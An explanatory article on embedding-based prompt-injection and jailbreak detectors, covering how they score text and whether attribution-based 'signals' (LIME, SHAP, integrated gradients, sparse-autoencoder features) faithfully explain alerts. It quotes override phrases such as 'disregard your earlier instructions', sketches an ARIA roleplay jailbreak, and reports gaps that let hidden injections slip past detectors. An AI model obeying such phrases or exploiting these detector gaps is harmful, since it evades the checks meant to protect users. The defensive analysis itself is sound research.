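# Readable, severity-rated signals from embedding-based threat detectors, and whether they are faithful

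## What does an embedding-based threat detector compute, and what is a signal?

An embedding-based threat detector reads a piece of text, such as an email, a web page or a prompt to a chatbot, and estimates how likely the text is to contain an attack. A neural network first turns the text into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a smaller model turns that list into a score. Much recent work on these detectors concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. The attacker can type the instructions directly or plant them in material the model will process later, such as a support ticket. Researchers call the second method indirect prompt injection.

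Someone who has to act on a threat score of 0.95 has nothing to check, so some security tools attach short statements, called signals, to an alert, such as "attempt to override instructions, severity high". What the detector calculates determines whether these signals should be read as its reasons, which is how people naturally read them.

### From message to score

Suppose an AI assistant summarises its owner's emails. One email contains an instruction to disregard earlier instructions, a request to send a file to an outside address, and an ordinary mailing-list footer.

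The email goes first to the encoder, the network that turns a text into its embedding. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. The encoder splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The network's layers rework these vectors, and a last step reduces them to a single vector, the embedding, for example by averaging. An encoder's embeddings all have the same number of coordinates, however long the text. That number is usually 768 to 4,096 according to *LDIR* (2025), though compact encoders use fewer. Texts with related meanings tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions, which is why the same encoders also work for search.

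The embedding then goes to the classifier head, the smaller model that turns it into a threat score. In the simplest case the head has one weight *w* for each coordinate *x* of the embedding, plus a constant *b*, the bias:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

The result, *z*, is the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), maps it to a value between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.95 and −3 becomes 0.05. Developers usually read *p* as the probability of an attack, although the formula doesn't guarantee that 95 out of 100 texts with a score of 0.95 are attacks. The detector raises an alert if *p* reaches a threshold that its operator has chosen.

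Other heads replace the weighted sum with decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to single coordinates, such as whether coordinate 40 is above 0.02, and the head combines the results of several hundred trees. Many developers leave the encoder frozen and train only the head on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. The individual developer goodwiinz instead retrains the encoder (*injection-aware-mpnet*, undated model card) to separate injections from harmless text that contains words like "ignore". That detector also cuts long documents into overlapping windows and keeps only the highest window score, which narrows down which passage the score came from.

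Probes are a related family of detectors that have no separate encoder. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, often those of the model it protects. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes back to a technique for diagnosing what information a frozen model's internal states contain, which safety researchers later turned into monitors that need little compute. A linear probe does the same arithmetic as the head above, but its vector comes from the language model's activations instead of a separate encoder. An embedding detector needs only the text, so it can screen inputs for any model, whereas people who can reach a model only through a provider's interface can't use a probe because they lack access to the model's internals.

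### A detector small enough to check by hand

Anyone can work out what drove the score of a made-up detector with two coordinates, which is hard to do for a real one. In this example, three kinds of phrase each add a fixed vector to a message's embedding: an override phrase adds (1, 0), a request to send a file out adds (0, 1), and a mailing-list footer adds (2, 2). All other text adds nothing. The weights are (1, 1) and the bias is −3. The threshold is a probability of 0.5, which is the same as a logit of 0.

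| Message contains | Embedding | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override phrase only | (1, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Override phrase and file request | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Footer only | (2, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Override phrase and footer | (3, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |
| All three | (3, 3) | 3 | 0.95 |

The email to the assistant contains all three phrases, so its logit is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 and its probability is 0.95, and the detector correctly raises an alert. But it would miss the same attack without the footer, which gets a probability of 0.27, and it would raise an alert for a harmless newsletter, which gets 0.73. Training could produce such a detector if the attack emails in the training data happened to have footers and the harmless ones did not.

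In a real encoder, a phrase does not make the same contribution to every message's embedding, because the vector for each word depends on the words around it. Averaging also dilutes a short phrase in a long text. Many systems also rescale every embedding to length 1, which keeps its direction but discards its original length. After that step, (2, 2) and (3, 3) would be the same vector, so no head could distinguish the newsletter from the attack.

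### Two detectors from the literature

Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, believed their study was the first to test this design on malicious prompts. They gathered 467,057 distinct prompts from six public datasets, 23.5 percent of them malicious, and kept a fifth for testing. They tried three encoders, with embeddings of 1,536, 1,024 and 384 numbers, and three heads: logistic regression, which is the weighted sum described above, and two tree ensembles, XGBoost and random forest. A random forest on the longest embeddings, from OpenAI, did best, with an AUC of 0.764. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression on the same embeddings reached only 0.637, and when they projected the embeddings onto a plane, they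 found no clear boundary between malicious and benign prompts.

The reported precision (the share of alerts that are right) is 0.867, and the reported recall (the share of attacks caught) is 0.870. These figures cannot describe the attacks alone, because with attacks at 23.5 percent of the data, they would require an AUC of at least 0.83, which is higher than the one reported. They are consistent with averages over both classes weighted by size, and if the AUC was computed from the detector's yes-or-no outputs, as seems likely from the numbers, the best detector caught only about 56 percent of attacks. The comparison with four rival detectors looks unreliable for a similar reason, since two of them have an AUC near 0.5 and a precision of about 0.76, which is the share of *benign* prompts in the data.

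*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector with a slightly different job, stopping harmful and jailbreak prompts before they reach a chatbot. A preprocessor first decodes any text that an attacker has disguised in Base64, a common encoding that turns words into strings of letters and digits. BGE-small, an off-the-shelf encoder with 33 million parameters, then produces an embedding of 384 numbers, which the system rescales to length 1 and passes to one of seven interchangeable heads. The default threshold is 0.25, or a logit of about −1.1. The heads were trained on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 benign prompts.

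The best head, a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, reached an AUC of 0.990, a precision of 0.952 and a recall of 0.959. Logistic regression reached 0.984, 0.936 and 0.947, so in this data a weighted sum separates the classes almost as well as trees do. Encoding takes about 35 milliseconds, which is most of the running time. The abstract reports 95.9 percent recall at 37.6 milliseconds, but the recall is from one head and the time is from another, though their times differ by only a few milliseconds.

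There is more reason to doubt the accuracy itself. All the harmful training prompts came from one collection and all the benign ones from another, so a head could score well by telling the collections apart. Ahmed and colleagues also report inconsistent false-positive results. They give a rate of 5.4 percent for logistic regression, and a precision of 0.952 implies a similar rate for the best head, but elsewhere they write that no benign test prompt scored above 0.027. For the same detector and data, that would mean no false positives at a threshold of 0.25. The rise from 0.764 to 0.990 is weak evidence of progress between 2024 and 2026, since the two studies used different data and looked for different things.

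Neither system gives reasons for its output. Reflex-Guard outputs a probability and a decision to block or allow. The two studies therefore cover how a detector scores text, but leave open how to turn that score into a signal.

### Why a coordinate has no name

A single coordinate of a neural embedding generally does not stand for a readable concept such as "attempts to override instructions", so an analyst usually cannot find the reasons for a detector's output by reading the embedding directly. This was possible with the older bag-of-words method, where each coordinate counts the occurrences of one word and an analyst could see that "password" appears four times.

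The toy detector shows why. Suppose its plane is rotated by 45 degrees, so that the new first coordinate is (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2 and the new second coordinate is (*x*₂ − *x*₁)/√2. The override phrase now adds (0.71, −0.71) instead of (1, 0), the file request adds (0.71, 0.71) and the footer adds (2.83, 0). If the weights are rotated in the same way, they become (1.41, 0). The email's embedding is now (4.24, 0) and its logit is 1.41 × 4.24 − 3, which is still 3. Every other message keeps its logit too. The first coordinate, which used to respond to override phrases and footers but not to file requests, now responds to all three, and the second coordinate has no influence on the logit. An analyst who had named the coordinates would have to rename them after the rotation, even though the detector behaves identically.

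Applying the same rotation to both vectors in a weighted sum leaves the result unchanged. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) makes this point for models that pass embeddings to a prediction layer, where the predictions determine the combined effect of the embedding and the layer but not the embedding's coordinates. According to *Word Embeddings* (2020), two training runs of the same method on the same text produce essentially the same space in different random orientations. Tree heads are a partial exception because they split on single coordinates, so a rotation would change the trees that training produces. This makes the head sensitive to the orientation, but it doesn't give the coordinates a meaning.

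Some training methods do fix the coordinates. Matryoshka training requires the first few numbers of an embedding to work as a shorter embedding on their own. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) shows that this requirement orders the coordinates by usefulness for the training task. The common version checks only a few lengths, however, so it still permits rotations within each block of coordinates. Checking every length removes that freedom too, at least in the linear models covered by the proof. Even so, labeling a coordinate "most useful" would not help anyone reading an alert.

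A second obstacle is that encoders appear to pack many more features into an embedding than it has coordinates, so each coordinate takes part in many features. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a few active features out of many. They turned embeddings of 1,024 numbers into 12,288 features, with only 32 active for any one sentence, and kept about 93 percent of the variation in the originals. A language model could then label many of the features, including "Industrial Safety" and "Reference to Number 21". Others stayed mixed, such as one that responds to Ajax the football club, the warship and the Greek hero. Embeddings therefore do contain nameable features, but these have to be extracted, and their names are a further interpretation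 that could be wrong. Shin and Kim worked on Wikipedia sentences and search, and did not study a threat detector.

### What a signal consists of

A signal is a short readable statement attached to an alert that names a supposed reason for it. For the email above, it might look like this:

> Attempt to override instructions. Evidence: "disregard your earlier instructions". Effect: raised the score. Severity: high.

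A signal has a name, which puts the reason for the score into a category the reader knows, and evidence, usually the passage the name refers to. It also has a direction, since part of the text can lower the score as well as raise it, and a severity rating, such as low, medium, high or critical. Real systems often leave some of these out, most often the direction. Without it, the reader will probably assume that whatever the signal mentions counted towards the alert.

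Rule-based detectors can produce such statements with almost no extra work. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes early open-source tools that pair lists of text patterns with severity labels. If the pattern for "ignore previous instructions" matches, the tool can report the pattern, the matching words and the label, and the match is what the tool acted on. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) compares the two approaches. One of its detectors is a frozen BGE-small encoder with logistic regression, which gives a score. Another is a set of structural checks, with names such as hierarchy_override, system_spoof and role_redefine, that records which rules fired for each prompt. But attackers can get past pattern rules by rephrasing, which is a large part of the case for embeddings.

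An embedding detector produces no such record, because no rule fired. Someone has to construct its signals afterwards, typically from a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. These signals are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure computes them after the decision, so they can misrepresent how the detector reached its score.

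### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws a distinction that most of the later work relies on. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output. A faithful signal therefore names something that drove the score in the stated direction. A plausible signal names something a reader would accept as a good reason, whether or not it affected the score.

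A signal can be faithful but implausible, or plausible but unfaithful, and the second case is the dangerous one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with none. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Because any explanation simplifies, they call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn" and treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

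Security writing often blurs the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), a review of explanation methods in security, uses the example of a port scan, in which an attacker tries many connections to find a way in. It calls the model's decision trustworthy if the explanation points to many short connections with few successful logins, as an analyst would expect. But agreement with the analyst's expectations shows only that the explanation is plausible. If the model had in fact reacted to a quirk of the network where the training data came from, an explanation method biased towards the expected features would look just as good. The slip is confined to the example, since the review does list fidelity to the model among the properties that an explanation needs.

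### Three questions about one alert

An analyst checking an alert with a signal attached needs to find out whether the alert is correct, whether the signal is true of the text, and whether what the signal names drove the score. The analyst can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Whether an alert is correct depends first on what counts as an attack. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five methods that read a model's internals, using 2,000 injection attempts on each of two open-weight models, and separated the attempts the model obeyed from those it did not. On one of the models, Qwen3.6, a probe trained to spot injections distinguished failed attacks from harmless text with an AUC of 0.898, but successful attacks with an AUC of only 0.637. A method that measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's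 instruction showed the reverse pattern, with 0.691 for failed attacks and 0.949 for successful ones. The study adapted all five methods to a single prompt format, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, detecting that an injection is present is different from detecting that it is working, and a detector that reads only the text cannot observe whether the model is obeying the injection.

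Most of a detector's alerts can also be false even when the detector looks accurate. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), who run a detection platform at Cisco, note in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* that attacks make up a small share of real traffic, so operators need very low false-positive rates. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack. With the recall and false-positive rate reported for Reflex-Guard's logistic regression, a detector would flag 947 attacks and about 54,000 harmless messages out of a million, so fewer than one alert in fifty would be correct.

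The easiest thing to check is whether the signal is true of the text, since the analyst only has to read the message. But the analyst can mistake this for a check of the detector. In the toy example, the signal reads "attempt to override instructions", the email contains the override phrase, and the alert is correct. Yet deleting that phrase only lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.88, whereas deleting the footer instead lowers it to 0.27 and removes the alert.

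Something similar happens in detectors that people use. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three ready-made injection classifiers on innocently worded instructions hidden inside a longer document. These are genuine injections, but the classifiers gave them average scores of only 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003. The larger version of Prompt-Guard-2, a classifier from Meta, scored harmful instructions at 0.105 when they stood alone and 0.072 inside a document. Innocent instructions scored 0.001 alone and 0.005 inside a document. The score therefore depends on how harmful the instruction sounds and barely on whether it is hidden in a document. If this classifier did raise an alert on a document containing a harmful instruction, the signal "instruction hidden in document" would describe the text correctly but mostly misreport what produced the score. The three classifiers are fine-tuned models, without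 the frozen encoder and separate head described above, but a signal can be true of the text and wrong about the score in either design.

A false alarm can also come with a faithful signal. If the toy detector flags a harmless newsletter with the signal "mailing-list footer, raised the score", the alert is wrong, but the signal is faithful because the footer did raise the score. The analyst will think this is a silly reason to stop an email, but it is the only signal in the example that would lead somebody to fix the detector.

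## How is the detector's score traced back to the input?

Deleting the footer from the toy email and seeing the score fall is a crude form of feature attribution. The better-known methods refine this by comparing the detector's score with the score it would give if parts of the text were absent, then dividing the difference among the parts. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that all of them depend on assumptions, because someone has to decide what "absent" means and what to compare the text with.

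### Removing words one at a time

For a text *x* and a detector with score *f*, removal gives word *i* the attribution

*a*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*)

A text of *n* words needs *n* + 1 runs of the detector, one for the full text and one for each deletion. In the toy email, the units can be whole phrases. Deleting either the override phrase or the file request lowers the logit from 3 to 2, and deleting the footer lowers it to −1, so the attributions are 1, 1 and 4. They add up to 6, the difference between the email's logit of 3 and an empty message's logit of −3.

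This works because each phrase in the toy detector acts on its own. Suppose instead that the attacker writes the override phrase twice and the encoder counts it only once. Deleting either copy alone leaves the logit unchanged, so each copy gets an attribution of 0, although deleting both would lower the logit by 1. Deletion can also leave broken sentences, and a detector that never saw such text in training may change its score for that reason alone. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) raises this objection to experiments that alter parts of an image.

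### LIME: fitting a simple model around one text

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed deleting many words at once, in many random combinations. Their method, LIME, runs the detector on each shortened text *z* and then fits a simple model *g* to the scores. The simple model is a weighted sum with one weight for each word that is still present. LIME chooses the weights that minimise

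Σ *π*(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

where *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/*σ*²) gives more influence to texts that remain close to the original. *D* is the distance from the original and *σ* sets how quickly the influence fades. To keep the result readable, LIME first picks a limited number of words and fits weights only for those. The weights are the attributions.

In the toy detector, the logit is a weighted sum of phrases, so with enough samples and room for all three phrases, the fit recovers the weights 1, 1 and 4. LIME assumes that a real detector's score is also approximately a weighted sum near a given text. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where this assumption fails, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They also point out that the units chosen for the explanation can be unable to express what the model does. For example, no list of image patches can explain a classifier that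 labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Likewise, no list of words can express that a detector reacted to a message's length or layout.

Within those limits, LIME can expose a bad classifier. In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class.

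### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a text, the procedure starts from an empty message, puts the words back in some order and records how much each one raises the score when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders:

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

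The sum runs over every set *S* of words that excludes word *i*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*. If the encoder registers a repeated override phrase only once, whichever copy comes first in an order gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each copy therefore averages 0.5, which is more sensible than the 0 that each gets from removal.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions account for the whole score, a missing feature gets zero attribution, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters more. The proof doesn't show that these are the properties an analyst needs.

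The full calculation requires a score for every subset of words, which means more than a million runs for a message of 20 words. SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's name for a family of Shapley values based on expected scores, which in practice usually have to be estimated. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, scores a sample of subsets and fits a weighted sum to them, much as LIME does, but with different sample weights. A subset that keeps *k* of *n* words gets the weight

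(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) · *k* · (*n* − *k*) ]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words. In a ten-word message, a subset that keeps one word or nine words counts 70 times as much as one that keeps five. LIME, by contrast, gives little influence to a text with only one word left, because it is so far from the original.

SHAP treats an absent feature as unknown and uses the expected score given the remaining features. That expectation is hard to compute, so the usual shortcut fills in absent features with values from other data, as if the features were independent. Sarpong and Commey note that the shortcut agrees with the exact definition only when the features are independent. Words are not independent, so the two will generally give different attributions for text.

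### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients fades the words in instead of deleting them. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when an input changes slightly, and a plain gradient misleads where the score has flattened out. In the toy detector, a small increase in the logit raises the probability at a rate of 0.25 when the probability is 0.5, but at only 0.045 when it is 0.95. A confident detector can thus make every word look unimportant. Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input *x*′, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input *x*:

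IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

For a text, *x* is the list of token vectors that enter the encoder, not the single embedding that comes out. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the path, then sums the attributions over each token's coordinates to get one number per token. The attributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. The method assumes that the detector behaves sensibly along the whole path, although a vector halfway between the baseline and "disregard" is not the vector of any word.

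All the methods give 1, 1 and 4 for the toy email's logit. They part company if *f* is the probability:

| Phrase | Logit, any method | Probability, removal | Probability, Shapley | Probability, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override phrase | 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| File request | 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Footer | 4 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Total, before rounding | 6 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

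The email's probability is 0.91 higher than an empty message's, but removing each phrase in turn accounts for only part of that difference. The phrases do not interact in this encoder, so the shortfall comes entirely from the sigmoid, which makes each phrase's effect on the probability depend on which other phrases are present. This is a good reason to compute attributions on logits. Readers also need to know which scale a tool uses for the attributions it reports.

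### Compared with what?

The toy attributions of 1, 1 and 4 compare the email with an empty message. A harmless newsletter with the same footer would be an equally reasonable baseline. Its logit is 1, which is 2 below the email's, so the attributions become 1 for the override phrase, 1 for the file request and 0 for the footer. Both sets of attributions are correct, but an analyst who sees only the second set won't learn that the footer can set off the alarm by itself.

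For images, a black picture is a natural baseline. Text has no obvious equivalent, so researchers have tried several options. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros for each token and recommend checking that the baseline's score is near zero. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports a case where integrated gradients picked out no clear pattern, and speculates that the zero baseline was the cause. Another option is the padding token, which extends short texts to a standard length. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that an untrained padding vector could by chance lie close to a real word's vector, and prefers the mask token, which some models are trained to replace with the missing word.

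*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports measurements that also support using the mask token as the baseline, at least for longer texts. The model's output was 0.05 for a baseline of 25 mask tokens and 0.80 for 25 padding tokens. For a single token, the output was 1.36 with the mask token and 1.40 with the padding token, so neither baseline was neutral for very short texts.

The mask token is a useful baseline only if the model has learned what it means. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it because its model constantly saw masked words in training, and notes that autoregressive models, which learn by predicting the next token, have no such baseline. Those models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The choice of baseline therefore depends on how the encoder was trained, and it is only one of several settings. *Will You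 Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) counts eight versions of integrated gradients from three choices: zeros or a mask-type token, 100 or 1,000 steps, and logit or probability.

### When the encoder sits behind an API

Integrated gradients requires the gradient of the score with respect to the token vectors, which can't be computed without access to the inside of the encoder. A company that sells embeddings through an API doesn't provide that access, because the API only takes in text and returns a vector. The detector's owner can therefore compute gradients through the head but not through the encoder. The remaining methods are removal, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which only alter the text and rescore it.

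Integrated gradients don't work with a tree-based head, even when the owner runs the encoder locally, because the head's score changes only in jumps and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. The best detector in Ayub and Majumdar's study, a random forest on OpenAI embeddings, has both a tree-based head and an encoder that the owner can't run locally. Reflex-Guard's best head is also tree-based, but its encoder is open.

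Altering the text works on any detector but takes time, because every altered text has to go through the encoder again. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest with 5,000 samples in under 3 seconds, but their forest didn't need a neural encoder. At Reflex-Guard's 35 milliseconds per text, 5,000 samples would take almost three minutes if processed one after another. Batching the texts or using fewer samples would shorten that, but a system that must attach a signal to every alert within a second has time for few samples.

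### Two hops from score to words

So far, we have treated the encoder and the head as a single function from words to score. A standard attribution tool applied to the head alone gives attributions for the embedding's coordinates, because those are the head's inputs. If the head is a weighted sum, coordinate *j* contributes *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ to the logit, compared with a vector of zeros. Lundberg and Lee give the formula for a comparison with the average input, *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − average of *x*ⱼ), which holds if the features are independent.

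The toy email has the embedding (3, 3) and the weights are (1, 1), so each coordinate contributes 3 to the score. The analyst learns nothing from this split, because neither coordinate has a name. The split also depends on the choice of axes. After the 45-degree rotation described earlier, one coordinate contributes 6 and the other 0, although every message keeps its score. The phrases contribute 1, 1 and 4 both before and after the rotation.

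Explaining an embedding detector through its head therefore takes two steps, first from the score to the coordinates and then from the coordinates to the words. In the toy detector, the second step is simply to divide each coordinate's value among the parts of the input that contributed to it. Coordinate 1 has a value of 3, with 1 from the override phrase and 2 from the footer. Coordinate 2 also has a value of 3, with 1 from the file request and 2 from the footer. The footer contributes 2 + 2 = 4 in total.

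*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) gives a general procedure for tracing a score back through a chain of different kinds of models, such as a neural encoder followed by trees. It computes approximate Shapley values for the last model and passes them back through the earlier ones, using a method suited to each type. For neural networks, it uses an approximation called DeepLIFT, which replaces gradients with finite differences from a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues object to this replacement because finite differences don't obey the chain rule that makes gradients combine correctly. As a result, two networks that give identical outputs for every input can receive different attributions.

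Tracing the score back to the embedding's coordinates is easier than tracing it from there to the words. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) points out that if the head is a weighted sum, several gradient methods all recover the direction of the weight vector. For smooth heads in general, *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) argues that the plain gradient is the right tool. It reports that LIME and SHAP can give unfaithful results even for logistic regression, though LIME did well overall. The argument for the gradient covers continuous inputs, such as coordinates. Words are discrete, and the paper attributes much of the gradient's reputation for noise to its use on discrete data, so it is doubtful that the gradient would work well for the words.

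### What breaks in a real encoder

Each phrase in the toy detector adds the same vector to every message that contains it, so there is one correct way to divide the embedding among the phrases. Real encoders don't allow this, even when their arithmetic looks similar. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) describes a jailbreak detector that produces a vector of 64 numbers for each token, averages these vectors, and takes a weighted sum of the result. Its logit splits exactly into one share per token, plus the bias. But the layers that produce the vectors process the tokens in order and carry information forward, so the vector at "materials" also depends on the words before it, and part of its share may be due to a word ten places earlier.

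Rescaling embeddings to length 1 causes problems even in the toy detector. The email's vector (3, 3) and the (1, 1) left after deleting the footer both become (0.71, 0.71), so with the old weights of (1, 1), the footer's attribution falls from 4 to 0. Deleting either the override phrase or the file request lowers the weighted sum slightly, from 1.41 to 1.39, but deleting both leaves it at 1.41. An empty message, the obvious baseline, has the vector (0, 0), which cannot be rescaled, so it can no longer be used.

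Averaging also makes a neutral token's attribution depend on whether the token is deleted or masked. Suppose three tokens would add 6, 0 and 0 to the logit, and the encoder averages them to get 2. Deleting one of the neutral tokens raises the average to 3, so that token gets an attribution of −1, as if it were evidence that the message is harmless. Replacing it with an equally neutral mask token leaves the average at 2, so its attribution is 0. Neither value is a mistake, since harmless padding does dilute an attack, but a signal worded "this word lowered the score" would mislead most readers.

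Sometimes the methods disagree because no fact determines which is right. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with one input at 1, the other at 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input at 1, because only that input limits the score, whereas the Shapley method gives each input half. The researchers call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". A detector that responds only when a message contains both an instruction and a destination for the stolen file would pose the same problem. On real models, the methods often rank the same features differently.

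### Giving the vector features with names

Attributions to words show which passages moved the score, but not what those passages have in common. Researchers have tried to supply that by replacing the nameless coordinates with features that people can name, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The standard form, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets it out for detectors of machine-written text, turns a vector *h* into a much longer vector *z* and then tries to rebuild *h* from it:

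*z* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁), *ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous active features. Some versions keep the *k* largest features and set the rest to zero.

A developer can then train a classifier head on *z* instead of *h*. The logit is a weighted sum in which feature *j* contributes its activation times its weight, *z*ⱼ*w*ⱼ. This makes a new detector, so its feature contributions do not explain a detector that takes *h* as input. To explain an existing linear head with weights *w*, the developer can substitute the reconstruction *ĥ* for the embedding *h*. Feature *j* then contributes *z*ⱼ times the dot product of *w* with the feature's column in *W*₂, and a remainder, *w* · (*h* − *ĥ*), is not attributed to any feature. Even if the reconstruction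 is close, this remainder could have a large effect on the threat score or none.

The toy email also shows that an SAE can reconstruct an embedding well but describe the text badly. Suppose an SAE has one feature for each type of phrase. It could decompose (3, 3) into one override phrase, one file request and one footer. It could also decompose (3, 3) into one and a half footers, and training favours this result because it uses fewer active features. The explanation would then attribute all 6 points of the logit to the footer and omit the attack phrases. Such collisions are hard to avoid with only two coordinates. They are easier to avoid with hundreds, but they can still arise because an SAE has more features than the embedding has coordinates.

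Several groups have applied SAEs to text-embedding models in the past two years, mostly for search. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) and *Latent Terms* (2026) both extract features from encoders that match queries to documents. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) is more useful for judging feature names, because it checks sentence-level features against concepts known in advance, such as "the subject of this sentence is *actor*". Features from an ordinary SAE matched these concepts less well than features trained to match them, so an ordinary SAE may not have a feature for the concept an analyst wants. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for classifiers that shows the snippets that activate a feature and the classifier's errors on them. Users can also enter new text to see whether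 the feature responds. None of these papers is about detecting attacks.

### One flagged prompt, feature by feature

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies the method to attack detection. The detector is a probe that reads the activations of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, at the token that marks the end of the user's message. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns these activations into 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a typical token, and logistic regression computes the score from those features.

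The example prompt proposes a creative-writing game. It casts the chatbot as ARIA, an AI from a universe without restrictions, and then asks what ARIA would say about making energetic materials. The detector gives it a score of 0.896, well above the threshold of 0.5. Fomin lists the ten features that contributed most:

| Name given to the feature | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
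| Toxic roleplay | 9.84 | 1.62 | 15.89 |
| Harmful AI responses | 17.55 | 0.77 | 13.44 |
| Non-English/encoding | 1.77 | 6.09 | 10.79 |
| Dual-mode jailbreaks | 4.04 | 1.00 | 4.05 |
| Chemical/explosive | 3.22 | 0.98 | 3.16 |
| Robot/persona roleplay | 2.88 | 1.05 | 3.01 |
| "Ignore safety" | 3.88 | 0.64 | 2.50 |
| Inappropriate with minors | 5.97 | 0.38 | 2.29 |
| Garbled characters | 1.92 | 1.18 | 2.27 |
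| Multilingual | 2.40 | 0.94 | 2.27 |

Fomin concludes that the detector correctly identified several signs of an attack, citing the three roleplay and jailbreak features, the chemical one and "Ignore safety". Those five contribute 28.61 of the 59.67 in the table, slightly less than half. Three of the others have names related to foreign languages or scrambled text and together contribute 15.33, although the prompt is in plain English. Another feature's name refers to minors, whom the prompt doesn't mention.

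The total is also far larger than the final logit. A probability of 0.896 corresponds to a logit of only about 2.15, so the bias and the features missing from the table must together contribute about −57.5. That could be one large negative bias, many small pieces of evidence that the prompt is harmless, or both. Either way, a top-ten list shows only what pushed the score up. The final logit is a small difference between two large sums, and every contribution in the table is larger than that difference. Removing the 2.27 from "Multilingual" and leaving everything else unchanged would lower the score to 0.47, below the threshold, so by this arithmetic a feature that seems irrelevant was as necessary to the alert as "Ignore safety".

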